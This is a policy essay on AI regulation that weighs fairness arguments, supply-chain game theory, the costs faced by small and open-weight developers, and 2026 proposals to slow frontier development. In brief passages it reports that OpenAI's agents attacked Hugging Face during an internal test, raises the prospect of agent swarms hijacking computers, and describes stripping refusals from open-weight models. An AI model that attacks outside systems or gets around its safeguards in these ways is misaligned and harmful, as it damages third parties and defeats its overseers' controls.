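Philosophers disagree about whether people who owe something to a shared scheme may choose how to repay it. Klosko discusses Jiafeng Zhu and Brookes Brown, who think they may. Both use the example of John, who likes to run on paths that his neighbours clean every Saturday. He refuses to help clean, but each week he bakes cakes for the cleaners, who enjoy them very much. It is hard to accuse John of free riding. Zhu concludes that owing a fair return does not by itself mean having to obey the law, since a citizen might make a fair return in some other way.

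Brown adds that governments do not produce large public goods through legal commands alone. National defence also depends on scientists, workers and companies, many of them motivated by patriotism or money. On this view, a person could repay her fellow citizens by contributing to that wider effort instead of doing exactly what the law demands. Klosko replies that the principle of fairness covers only the parts of the effort where others accept burdens under common rules. Someone may owe gratitude for the rest, and may choose how to show it.

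His main objection is that people are poor judges of their own contributions. In one example, Dolores dislikes driving, so she writes a poem for the neighbours who take turns driving her children to school. She may sincerely consider this a fair exchange, but she is biased in her own favour. The neighbours can be biased too. In another example, they trim the trees on their street and tell Clara to paint the firehouse in return. Klosko thinks this is unfair even if the two jobs are equally hard, because the neighbours chose the work without asking her.

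People can often settle such disputes by negotiating. If the cleaners decide that cakes are not enough and John won't offer more, he can run somewhere else. But no one can avoid national defence by running somewhere else, so the people who provide it have less power to insist on a fair return. For such indispensable goods, Klosko again wants everyone to follow the result of a democratic vote. Otherwise some people would do too little, and their separate efforts might not produce a working defence.

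A defender of discretion can answer that one person's substitute does no harm while enough others follow the rules. Klosko grants that an army may need only half of those eligible to serve, but in that case a fair procedure, such as a lottery, should decide who is excused. Someone who excuses herself because others are serving takes an advantage that she could not allow everyone to have.

None of these philosophers discusses the AI Act, but their examples help clarify the choice it gives developers. A company that left its model unprotected and gave money to a university instead would be like John with his cakes, and the Act forbids this however generous the gift. Developers may, however, protect their models by unusual methods, which is more like a neighbour cleaning the same path with his own broom. Klosko could accept this arrangement because the law itself grants the choice and an official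 checks the result.

His argument for democratic decisions gives a reason to keep the code voluntary. Elected legislators and governments adopted the Act, whereas experts drafted the code and the Commission and national representatives endorsed it. A company that rejects the code therefore disagrees with the experts but can still respect the elected politicians' decision.

His worry about disorganised contributions applies to some safety measures more than others. Two developers can protect their weights in different ways without weakening each other's protection, provided both methods work. Incident reports are less useful if every company defines an incident differently, and models are hard to compare if each developer invents its own test. The EU has good reason to insist on a common format for those measures, while still letting developers add information they think the format leaves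 out.

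## Model makers and the firms that adapt their models: which of them a rule should bind

Many AI products pass through at least two companies before anyone uses them. A company that sells software for summarising doctors' notes, for example, will probably start with a general-purpose model such as GPT or Claude and adapt it for clinics. The maker of the model can't anticipate every clinical use, and the software company can't easily find flaws in the model. A legislature that wants safer medical software could bind either company or both.

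The EU AI Act imposes duties on both model makers and the firms that adapt their models. *Regulating AI Agents* explains that the Act distinguishes companies that make general-purpose models, companies that build systems from them, and organisations that use those systems. A company that turns someone else's system into a high-risk one takes on the provider's duties, and the original provider has to help it comply. Model makers usually have more expertise and money, while downstream companies know more about how people will use the product. Some safeguards, such as stopping a model from reproducing sensitive training data, work better if the maker installs them once than if every customer adds its own.

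The safety laws in California, New York and Illinois bind only large developers. Some critics of SB 1047, such as Andrew Ng, wanted the state to regulate the uses of AI, not the models. A recent economic model suggests that a weak rule that covers only uses can make products less safe.

### A game with two companies

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) use game theory to study a company that makes a general-purpose model and a specialist company that adapts it for a particular market. They examine how a rule for one company changes what the other does. Their paper, *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, has since appeared in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences.

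The regulator moves first and announces a minimum level of safety for the maker's model, for the finished product, or for both. The maker then decides how capable and how safe to make its model. The specialist sees the result and decides how much capability and safety to add. If either company stays out of the market, neither earns anything. Otherwise they sell the product and split the revenue, which is higher if the product is more capable or safer.

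The simplest version of the game ignores capability. If *m* is the level of safety the maker reaches and *s* is the level of the finished product, the revenue is *s*. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so each further improvement costs more than the last. If they share the revenue equally, their profits are:

- **Maker:** *s*/2 − *m*²
- **Specialist:** *s*/2 − (*s* − *m*)²

In the example below, one unit of money stands for $100 million.

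### Why a weak rule can backfire

Without a rule, the specialist receives half of the revenue from any safety it adds, so it stops at 0.25, beyond which more safety would cost it more than it would receive. The maker faces the same trade-off and also adds 0.25, which brings the finished product's safety level to 0.5. The product earns $50 million. Each company receives $25 million, spends $6.25 million and keeps $18.75 million.

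The maker would lose by supplying less safety. If it supplied none, the specialist would still add only 0.25, and the maker's half of the revenue would be $12.5 million.

Now suppose the law requires the finished product to reach 0.4 but places no requirement on the maker. The product's safety then falls to 0.4 from the 0.5 it reached without the rule. If the maker supplies no safety, the specialist has to add the whole 0.4 or leave the market. Adding it costs $16 million and brings the specialist $20 million, so it stays and keeps $4 million. The maker receives $20 million and spends nothing, which is better than the $18.75 million it made before.

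The maker is free riding on its own customer, rather than on its rivals as in the earlier example with five developers. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares this to a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but imposes no duties on their suppliers. The suppliers can relax their checks because they know the restaurants will catch the bad food.

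Laufer calls a rule weak if it requires no more safety than the companies would have reached anyway. In the example, the rule backfires if it requires a safety level between 0.375 and 0.5. Below 0.375, the maker would lose more revenue than it saved by changing course, so it carries on as before. Above 0.5, the rule requires more safety than the market supplied.

The table compares several rules, with profits in millions of dollars.

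| Rule | Safety from the maker | Safety of the product | Maker's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 18.75 | 18.75 |
| Product must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 20 | 4 |
| Product must reach 1 | 0.29 | 1 | 41.4 | 0 |
| Maker's model must reach 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 12.5 | 31.25 |
| Maker's model must reach 0.5 and product must reach 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 25 | 25 |

A strict rule for the specialist alone raises safety, but it lets the maker take all the profit. If the product must reach a safety level of 1, the maker supplies about 0.29, just enough to keep the specialist in business. A rule for the maker alone cannot reduce safety, because the specialist still adds 0.25 to the safer model, but the product ends up less safe than under a strict rule for both companies. If the law required a level above 2, the companies' costs would exceed their revenue and nobody would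 sell the product.

### When both companies gain

The last row of the table is an example from Laufer and colleagues. Each company spends $25 million on safety instead of $6.25 million, but the revenue doubles to $100 million, so both end up richer than without a rule.

The two companies could not reach the same result with a simple promise. If the maker kept its promise and supplied 0.5, the specialist could add 0.25 instead of 0.5 and keep $31.25 million instead of $25 million, leaving the maker with $12.5 million. The maker can foresee this, so it supplies only 0.25. A law that binds both companies would stop the specialist from cutting its contribution this way.

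The requirements need not be as high as in the table. If the maker had to reach 0.26 and the product 0.52, each company's profit would rise from $18.75 million to $19.24 million. Laufer and colleagues prove that small increases of this kind benefit both companies in a wide range of cases. But a very low requirement for the maker is not enough. If the maker had to reach only 0.05 and the product 0.4, the maker would cut its safety to 0.05, earn $19.75 million, and again leave the product at 0.4.

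One objection is that the two companies already have a contract, so they could write the safety levels into it. Laufer and colleagues assume that the contract only divides the revenue, and they leave more detailed contracts to later research. If the companies could measure safety and enforce the agreed levels in court, they might not need a law to secure the extra profit. A contract would do less for outsiders, because neither company has a reason to bargain on their behalf.

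### How general the result is

In the fuller game, the companies also choose how capable to make the product. Laufer and colleagues prove that if the companies would invest in both safety and capability without a rule, some weak rule for the specialist will backfire. The proof assumes, as the example does, that costs rise with the square of effort. Mutual gains need a further condition. If safety work also makes capability much cheaper to improve, the market may already reward the companies for doing both, and stricter rules may not raise their profits.

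Weak rules can still backfire when the companies are allowed to renegotiate their shares. Laufer and colleagues simulated 49,686 combinations of rules and revenue shares, and some weak rules backfired under all three standard bargaining methods they tried. The effect is smaller if the maker receives less of the revenue. With a fifth of the revenue instead of half, the maker in the example would cut its safety only if the rule required between 0.45 and 0.5.

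*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) points out that makers also sell specialists the computing power they need to adapt a model. If specialists use that computing power to do safety work the maker left undone, the maker could earn money from it, which would give it one more reason to do less.

For a rule to backfire, customers must also be willing to pay for safety. If they paid nothing for it, neither company would supply any without a rule, so a rule could not make the product less safe. A hospital will pay more for software that makes fewer mistakes, but few customers will pay more for a model that refuses to help a stranger build a weapon. Weak rules for specialists are therefore more likely to backfire for everyday errors than for the catastrophic risks that SB 1047 covered. For those risks, the greater worry is that the market supplies too little safety without a rule.

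In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models one maker and several competing specialists, such as travel agencies that use the same chatbot, and reaches a different result. In this model, minimum safety levels raise investment in safety whether they apply to the maker or to the specialists, and weak rules do not backfire. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' model, which uses a simple cost function and leaves out direct competition and a detailed bargaining process. Laufer and colleagues also say that future work should add competition.

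In Tsoy's analysis, competition usually leads specialists to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The maker may invest too little, because the specialists' fees do not fully reward it for the benefits of a safer model. Strict rules reduce profits and may slow adoption or drive the maker out of the market. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers only less serious errors.

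A legislature should therefore check whether a rule on specialists would backfire, without assuming that every such rule will. It still has a reason to include the maker in the rule, since in both models the maker can do too little when the market alone decides.

### Objecting to being bound alone

The table shows why a company might oppose a rule on its own but benefit from the same rule as part of a broader law. If a law required the maker's model to reach 0.5 but set no requirement for the finished product, the maker's profit would fall from $18.75 million to $12.5 million, so it would have good reason to object. If the law also required the specialist to bring the product to 1, the maker's profit would rise to $25 million. Similarly, the specialist would make nothing if the law bound it alone to reach 1, but $25 million if the law also bound the maker.

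A company with this objection would accept its own duty if its partner had one too, so it is not free riding. Its position is closer to an assurance problem. The objection also does not show that the rule has no value, and an official who counted the company as an honest holdout might drop a rule that both companies would have welcomed in another form.

However, each company would earn even more if the law bound only its partner. The maker earns $41.4 million when only the specialist has to meet the strict standard, and the specialist earns $31.25 million when only the maker does. A maker that asks the state to regulate uses, or a specialist that asks it to regulate models, may be sincere, but it also stands to profit.

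An official could ask an objecting company whether it would accept the duty if its partner had a matching one. If the company says yes, the legislature can meet the objection and improve the law by extending the duty to the partner. If it still says no, it may be holding out for a rule that binds only its partner, or it may sincerely think that the extra safety is worth less than it costs, and the answer won't show which. Laufer and colleagues suggest that gains from mutual commitment may also help explain why some companies openly call for regulation.

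### Liability, taxes and testing

A state could instead make companies pay for the harm they cause. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on Steven Shavell's 1987 economic analysis of accident law, which recommends placing liability on whoever can reduce the expected harm most cheaply. If several parties can each reduce it, a party that never has to pay will probably do too little. So if injured people could sue only the firm that adapted the model, the model's maker would have a reason to cut back on safety similar to the one it has under a weak rule.

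*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) identifies a different problem with liability. In the paper's model, a single developer decides whether to release a product that might harm people who don't use it. Nobody knows how large the harm will be, and the developer expects less harm than the rest of society does.

Suppose that releasing a product would earn the developer $100 million, and that the product will do either $1.5 billion of damage or none. The regulator puts the chance of damage at 10 per cent, and the developer puts it at 2 per cent. The expected damage is then $150 million by the regulator's estimate and $30 million by the developer's.

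If the developer is liable for all the damage and shares the regulator's estimate, it expects to lose $50 million and doesn't release the product. But by its own estimate it expects to pay only $30 million, so it releases the product. Liability also works badly if the developer can't afford to pay. If it could pay no more than the $100 million it earned, even a developer that accepted the regulator's estimate of 10 per cent would expect to pay only $10 million.

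A tax based on the regulator's own estimate could stop this release, but Guerreiro and colleagues show that a tax cannot easily control testing. An optimistic developer expects good results and counts little of the harm to others, so it will test its product on too many people. To correct this, the regulator would have to charge optimistic developers more, which requires knowing what they believe. Developers would then pretend to be more worried than they are, whereas the free rider in the earlier examples pretended to see no value in a safety measure. Whether a company has a reason to overstate or understate its concern depends on how the state will use its answer.

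Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage policy that does not depend on the developer's beliefs. If the risk is low, the regulator allows full release immediately. Otherwise, it allows the developer to test the product on a limited number of users. After the test, the regulator either approves the product for everyone or orders the developer to withdraw it. In their model, this policy produces the best outcome for society, even if the developer couldn't pay for the damage.

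In the example, the regulator estimates that immediate release has an expected loss of $50 million, while a ban gains nothing. A test that reliably revealed the danger would let the regulator approve the product nine times out of ten, for an expected gain of $90 million before the cost of the test. A developer that sincerely puts the chance of damage at 2 per cent has little reason to object, because it expects to pass the test 98 times out of 100 and to lose little beyond the cost of the test and the delay.

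Real tests are less reliable, and Guerreiro and colleagues assume that some uncertainty remains after testing. A regulator may therefore order a developer to withdraw a harmless product. They also warn that powerful companies may influence the regulator, that harms are hard to measure, and that high compliance costs could discourage innovation.

### Assumptions and evidence

Laufer and colleagues assume that both companies know what safety costs and what customers will pay for it, so neither can object to a rule out of sincere disagreement about risk. They also count only the companies' profits and the product's safety, and don't estimate the harm to anyone else. A rule that lowers both companies' profits could still be justified if it protected enough people.

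Guerreiro and colleagues include sincere disagreement, but they settle it by using society's estimate of the harm to define the best outcome. They also assume that developers are never more worried than society is. They show how a state can act on its own estimate when a developer disagrees, but not that the estimate is correct or why it should prevail, which is the question Locke and Klosko tried to answer.

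Their argument for testing also assumes that harm grows with the number of users, so that a small test is fairly safe, and that the harm stops once the developer withdraws the product. These assumptions are reasonable for a chatbot that spreads misinformation, but they do not fit the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents began during an internal test. For agents like these, the regulator would need to control the conditions of the test as well as its size.

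Laufer and colleagues assume that the specialist can see how safe the maker's model is and that anything the specialist does adds to that safety. They note that in practice adapting a model can weaken its safeguards, especially if its weights are open. A specialist may also not know what the maker has left undone. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites earlier work on the "accountability horizon", the point beyond which a company can see little of the chain, which is not far past its own contractual partners. If a maker cuts back on safety where the specialist can't see it, the specialist may not make up the difference, and the product could be less safe than Laufer and colleagues predict.

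No one has yet tested either model directly against real data. Laufer says in his essay that the model he built with his coauthors does not measure the effect of any existing law. Guerreiro and colleagues point out that more than 50 financial regulators now let firms try new products on limited groups of customers, an approach Britain introduced in 2015. They add that regulators have run similar pilot schemes for self-driving vehicles. These examples show that regulators can run such tests, but not that the tests work better than liability.

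*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* documents which companies depend on one another, and this could help researchers choose realistic assumptions. To find out whether weak rules backfire, they would also need to measure how much safety work model makers did before and after a rule bound their customers, and compare that with their work for customers in unregulated industries. As in the studies of Responsible Care, this would require consistent records from all the companies.

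## Small and open-weight developers: fixed costs and fair shares

A law that applies to every company in the supply chain can still burden some much more than others. A $10 million audit costs 10 per cent of annual revenue for a developer that earns $100 million, but only 0.1 per cent for one that earns $10 billion. Critics of the 2026 AI proposals argued that mandates would therefore protect the large companies asking for them.

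### Regulatory capture

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a federal law with compulsory risk assessments, audits, evaluators working inside the companies, and limits on the pace of development. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called this "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that these are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and that the plan "does not work at all for the long tail of small custom models" that businesses use. In a September post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he had already accused Anthropic and OpenAI of wanting evaluators to "police competitors who aren't even at the frontier".

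Suppose a law costs each of two rival firms 10 and makes nobody safer. The small firm cannot afford to comply and closes, and its customers are worth 30 to the large firm. The large firm gains a net 20, which gives it a reason unrelated to safety to support the law. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* predicts that Amodei's proposals would work this way. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that large laboratories also have a head start because they already employ the lawyers, security teams and technical staff that certification would require.

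Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, is more concerned with who writes the rules. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few dominant companies designing them. He compares outside evaluators of AI to credit-rating agencies. In 1975 the US securities regulator designated three agencies whose ratings would count under its rules, but never published criteria that would let a fourth qualify. Twenty-five years later there were still only three. The companies that issued securities paid for the ratings, and the agencies later gave subprime mortgage securities their top grade.

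*Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026) reports that Gomez wants the public and government to find the solutions, in consultation with industry. A legislature could satisfy him by writing the rules itself, but that would not satisfy Sacks, because an audit costs a small firm the same whoever drafted the law.

Reliable estimates of the cost of compliance are scarce. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That is $200 million a year, or 40 per cent of the revenue of a developer earning $500 million a year. But Anthropic chose to buy this service, and no law requires smaller companies to buy anything similar. A published safety framework or an incident report costs far less, so the objection is much stronger against some measures than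 others.

Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) argues for liability over audits because liability grows with the harm a product does. A start-up with a harmless product would pay little, but liability is weakest against a small firm that might cause a disaster it could never pay for.

### Dangerous models from small companies

VandeHei and Allen give the usual reply to Sacks, that small models can also be dangerous, especially if people can download and alter them. A small company may also own a powerful model or adapt one that somebody else trained.

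Developers of closed models use separate filters to screen out suspicious requests. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, can run it without such filters. Fortune's *Anthropic Fable and Mythos are restored* (2026) says that an attacker with the weights can also always find a way around refusals that the developer trained into the model. People already remove these refusals and share the resulting "abliterated" models. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics interviewed in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, says that removing refusals does not make a model more capable, but the model will answer questions it used to refuse. The same article cites Mozilla's estimate that the best open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones in September 2026.

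This is a good reply for powerful models, but not for most of Sacks's long tail. A model adapted to sort invoices threatens nobody. Xataka's *Frenar la IA suena a proteger a la humanidad* counts 151,448 models on Hugging Face derived from Qwen, a Chinese open-weight family, and no regulator could audit them all.

Most of those audits would be unnecessary anyway. If an evaluator tests the original model with its refusals removed, the results also cover every copy that differs only in having its refusals removed. A company that adapts a model would need a new test only if it might have added a dangerous ability, for example by training the model on virology data.

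### Dividing the bill

The state could also respond to Sacks by charging small firms less. Bieber and de Jongh summarise the rules philosophers have proposed for sharing the cost of discretionary public goods. If justice requires a public good, most of these philosophers leave the division of costs to a general theory of justice.

Suppose a large developer and a small one each need an audit that costs 10, so the total bill is 20. The audits make customers trust AI more, which is worth 100 to the large firm and 12 to the small one.

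| Rule | Large firm pays | Small firm pays | Large firm's net gain | Small firm's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal charges | 10 | 10 | 90 | 2 |
| Net gain in proportion to contribution | 17.9 | 2.1 | 82.1 | 9.9 |
| Equal net gain | 54 | −34 | 46 | 46 |

Liam Murphy and Thomas Nagel proposed the proportional rule, under which each firm gains 4.6 for every 1 it pays. Bieber and de Jongh attribute the equal-gain rule to David Miller. Under the equal-gain rule, the small firm gets its audit free and receives another 34 from its rival. But Taylor reads Miller as saying that charges should be proportional to benefits, which would give the same result as Murphy and Nagel's rule.

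Other philosophers specify a procedure instead of a result. Rawls's unanimity rule would protect a small firm that valued the audits at only 8, which could veto an equal charge of 10. But the rule would also let a firm that gains from the audits threaten a veto to get a lower charge.

Rawls later accepted majority voting, which sets no limit on what the outvoted pay. If two large firms and one small one had to cover a cost of 30, the large firms could vote to make the small one pay all of it, leaving it 18 worse off. Two small firms could also make a large one pay the full 30, although it would still be 70 better off. Rutger Claassen would therefore let the majority choose only among options between equal net benefits and equal overall welfare. Overall welfare includes what people already have.

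Claassen's range is very wide for companies. If the large firm starts with 1,000 and the small one with 50, equal overall welfare requires paying the small firm 509, so the majority could choose any payment between 34 and 509. A state has good reason to care how well its citizens live compared with one another, but little reason to make companies equally rich, especially since a small company's shareholders may be richer than a large one's.

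The proportional rule is easier to defend for companies. An ordinary mandate makes each firm pay for its own audit, which produces the equal charges in the first row of the table. Anthropic's proposed Advanced AI Framework (2026) suggests instead paying evaluators from an industry fund, to keep them independent of the companies they examine. If the fund charged developers in proportion to their revenue, the small firm would get the same audit for a fraction of the price. Revenue is only a rough guide to how much a firm benefits, but it is harder to misreport than the benefit itself.

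The state can reasonably divide the cost of common services, such as an incident database or standards for evaluators, among developers according to how much each benefits. But what a developer pays to contain the danger its own model creates should not depend on benefit. Even a small developer with a dangerous model is like a polluter, and the state has good reason to make it pay, perhaps with a loan or subsidy if it cannot afford the cost.

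### What fair shares do to Nozick's objection

Nozick's resident complained that he owed a full day of broadcasting even if he barely enjoyed the programmes or would rather have gone hiking. Taylor argues that much of this complaint disappears once the scheme divides its burdens fairly.

In Taylor's example, Joan and Roberta each get 10 units of benefit from public broadcasting and each pay 5 in tax. This looks fair, but Roberta could have spent her 5 on hiking equipment and gained 20. Taylor calls the 5 units the accounting cost. The economic cost also includes the benefits a person gives up by paying, so it is higher for Roberta than for Joan. If economic costs have to be proportional to benefits, the scheme cannot charge Roberta the same tax as Joan, and she can no longer complain that it ignores what she would rather have done with the money.

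Taylor leaves Nozick's objection to charging for gifts unanswered, and observes that it applies equally to Klosko's stricter version of the principle of fairness.

Taylor was not writing about companies, but his argument gives small developers a better case than their size alone does. A start-up may need $10 million to hire the engineers who will keep it in business, while losing the same amount would barely affect a large laboratory. Under the proportional rule, an honest holdout that objects to a discretionary good owes nothing if the good is worth nothing to it. In Taylor's view, a firm that benefits but sincerely believes otherwise still owes its share.

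Taken literally, however, the argument would give the largest discount to a developer racing to release its model first, because it loses customers with every week of delay. Taylor's rule does not lead to this result for essential goods, because he applies it only to optional ones and accepts that people may have to pay for essential goods without a proportionate return. A developer that skips a safeguard against mass casualties also makes part of its profit by exposing other people to danger, and it should not be able to count losing that profit as a reason to pay less.

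### Where the size thresholds fall

Existing laws and proposals mostly exempt small firms. SB 53's main duties, for example, apply only above a revenue threshold of $500 million. Anthropic's framework covers only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and are also large in financial terms, with annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. The company has since shared a draft bill based on the framework with members of Congress, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

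Under these thresholds, nearly all of the small companies Sacks was defending would be exempt. Anthropic's thresholds have also risen. *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, its earlier proposal, suggested a revenue cutoff of around $100 million. A company that wanted to burden start-ups would be unlikely to exempt more of them. It might still want to burden its large rivals, and Townhall names Meta as the competitor with the most to lose. But Meta made more than $60 billion in profit in the previous year, so it cannot plausibly claim that it can't afford an audit.

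A single cutoff is crude by the standard of the sharing rules. A developer just below it pays nothing and still benefits from any trust its rivals' precautions create. A developer that grows from $499 million to $501 million in revenue must pay the full $10 million for an audit after gaining only $2 million in sales, so it may delay its growth or split into two companies. A common fund with gradually rising charges would avoid this. The state could also phase in the duties, beginning with inexpensive ones such as incident reporting.

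Revenue is also a poor measure of danger. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports data from Vercel, a company that routes requests to many models. In August 2026, open-weight models handled 56 per cent of the text passing through Vercel's service but received only 14 per cent of the estimated spending. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* cites research that found closed models got about 80 per cent of use and 96 per cent of revenue. The two sources differ on how much open models are used, but in both, closed models earn six to eight times as much as open ones for the same amount of use.

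A developer with $80 million in revenue and a research budget of $300 million could therefore release a widely used model a few months behind the leaders without being subject to SB 53's main duties or Anthropic's framework. Anthropic acknowledges that dangerous models may become cheaper to train. It recommends that a government agency review the criteria every year and says a threshold based on capability may eventually make sense.

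In July 2026 Amodei went further and proposed safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He cited industry proposals that would exempt less capable models from start-ups and universities, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*. This approach matches the duties more closely to the danger, but someone must first test each model to find out whether it is capable enough to be covered. A law could begin with a short screening test, paid for by the state or a common fund, and impose the expensive duties only if the results were worrying, so that the developer of a harmless model would pay little or nothing.

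### After the weights are public

Open-weight developers can be large companies. Meta, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia were among the 77 organisations that signed a letter in July 2026 defending open-weight models. When developers publish a model's weights, they give up control over the copies, and this difficulty affects some duties much more than others.

| Duty | Before publishing the weights | Afterwards |
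|---|---|---|
| Test for dangerous abilities | Possible | Possible, but too late to stop the model spreading |
| Publish a safety framework and risk reports | Possible | Possible, with less information about how people use the model |
| Report serious incidents | Possible | Only those the developer hears about |
| Protect the weights from theft | Possible | Pointless for that model |
| Filter requests and watch for misuse | Possible | Only on the developer's own servers |
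| Withdraw a faulty model | Possible | The developer can publish a new version but cannot recall old copies |

Xataka argues that almost everything Amodei proposed in September is easy for a closed laboratory and impossible for an open one, since anybody can strip the safeguards from a published model. This is true of duties that depend on controlling every copy, but an open laboratory can still have a model tested before release, because an evaluator can measure what the model can do without its safeguards.

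A developer that publishes a model's weights makes some later duties impossible to carry out, which weakens its objection that those duties are unfair. Like a manufacturer that can never recall a product, it has more reason to check the model before release. If those checks find no dangerous ability, the later duties have little purpose and the law can drop them. The EU AI Act takes a similar approach, exempting open-source models from some duties unless they pose systemic risk.

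An unconditional exemption would be much harder to defend. In *AI #179 Part 2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that no law can both deal with catastrophic risk and let anyone publish any open model no matter what. He complains that some critics accuse a bill of trying to kill open source even when it imposes strict duties on closed laboratories and, in practice, none on open models.

A better argument for helping open-weight developers with the cost is that they create benefits they are not paid for. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI* quotes Amodei describing open-weight models without dangerous capabilities as "a public good", and they fit the economic definition well. A developer that gives a model away cannot recover the cost of an audit by raising the price. If the state wants more of these models, it could pay for the audits.

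### Spreading AI or containing it

Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes the underlying disagreement as whether safety comes from spreading powerful AI or containing it. Most supporters of open weights therefore share the goal of safety but disagree about how to achieve it. The signatories of the July letter admit that nobody can take back published weights and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need tools as good as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

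Hugging Face's experience supports the case for open-weight models. The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models* reports that when Hugging Face investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents, a commercial model's safeguards blocked its requests, so it turned to GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model.

Amodei agrees that open weights widen access and give customers more control, but he doubts that they always help defenders more than attackers. His example is biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly while a defence took years. Open weights may help defenders more in software and attackers more in biology. A developer that publishes its weights to help cyber defenders would still have little reason to refuse a test for biological dangers.

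A national law would leave a gap because copies of Qwen and DeepSeek models are already on computers all over the world. Restricting only American and European developers would therefore burden some of the companies best placed to compete with those models. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, as with other weakest-link goods.

### Interests on both sides

The large laboratories have commercial reasons to want rules that restrain cheaper competitors. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that many of their views on safety are "very genuinely held" but warned against letting them form a "safety cartel". Kristy Loke, who studies AI governance at King's College London, thinks the laboratories are worried about both safety and their business.

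Their critics have interests too. Cohere sells models that customers can run on their own computers, and it has agreed to a merger that values the combined company at about $20 billion, according to Observer's *Inside Cohere’s $20 Billion Sovereignty Bet, With Co-Founder Nick Frosst* (2026). BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* reports that Cohere also joined the call for open-weight models. Nvidia sells the chips people use to run these models. OpenAI also signed the letter, although Tom's Hardware says that it and Anthropic had been warning American officials about powerful Chinese open-weight models.

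These motives are a reason to check each side's claims, but they do not show whose claims are true. Sacks himself argued in September that customers want predictable models and that the leading laboratories face enormous liability if their products enable a cyberattack. If he is right, the laboratories have a selfish reason to take precautions that work.

A legislature can do more to limit opportunities for self-dealing than to change the motives for it. The American Conservative points out that METR, an evaluation group that says it takes no money from AI companies, gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy. That foundation's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. In its own framework, Anthropic suggests licensing evaluators, making them disclose conflicts of interest, and assigning highly rated ones to developers at random. This would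 make it harder for a developer to choose a friendly evaluator. The agency in charge would have to publish its criteria and let new evaluators qualify. Otherwise, it could create a closed list like the one Gomez describes in credit ratings.

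## Blocking releases and slowing development

None of the American state laws lets officials block a model's release if the developer has followed its own safety framework. A power to block releases, or a rule that slows development, would cost companies much more than reports and audits do. Yet some of the strongest calls for such rules in 2026 came from people who run or work for the leading AI companies, who argued that no company could slow down alone.

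### From an employee statement to a training delay

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, because competition discourages every company and country from slowing down by itself. They did not propose an immediate slowdown. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes one signatory, Dean Ball, who had in mind a temporary slowdown to a pace still much faster than today's.

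In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) asked companies to start slowing down. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents also alarmed him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could hijack computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

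Amodei saw little point in the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about dangerous AI from the weak models of the time. He thinks they can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk. He wants frontier companies to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies to agree on limits to the pace of development, and democratic governments to seek coordination with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, but it could not achieve the agreed limits or the international coordination alone.

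OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. Elon Musk also supported Amodei's essay. But the companies kept competing. The Standard's *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* reported that Anthropic was considering a release to counter OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after the essay, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post. On 28 September, however, OpenAI cancelled the release of Astra 6.1 because the model had not met its safety standards in internal tests, according to The Korea Times' *Trump touts AI boss pledge to self-regulate* (2026).

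The next day, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company will use internal controls to monitor its models, appoint a team to check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee the process. A company could take all four steps without slowing development.

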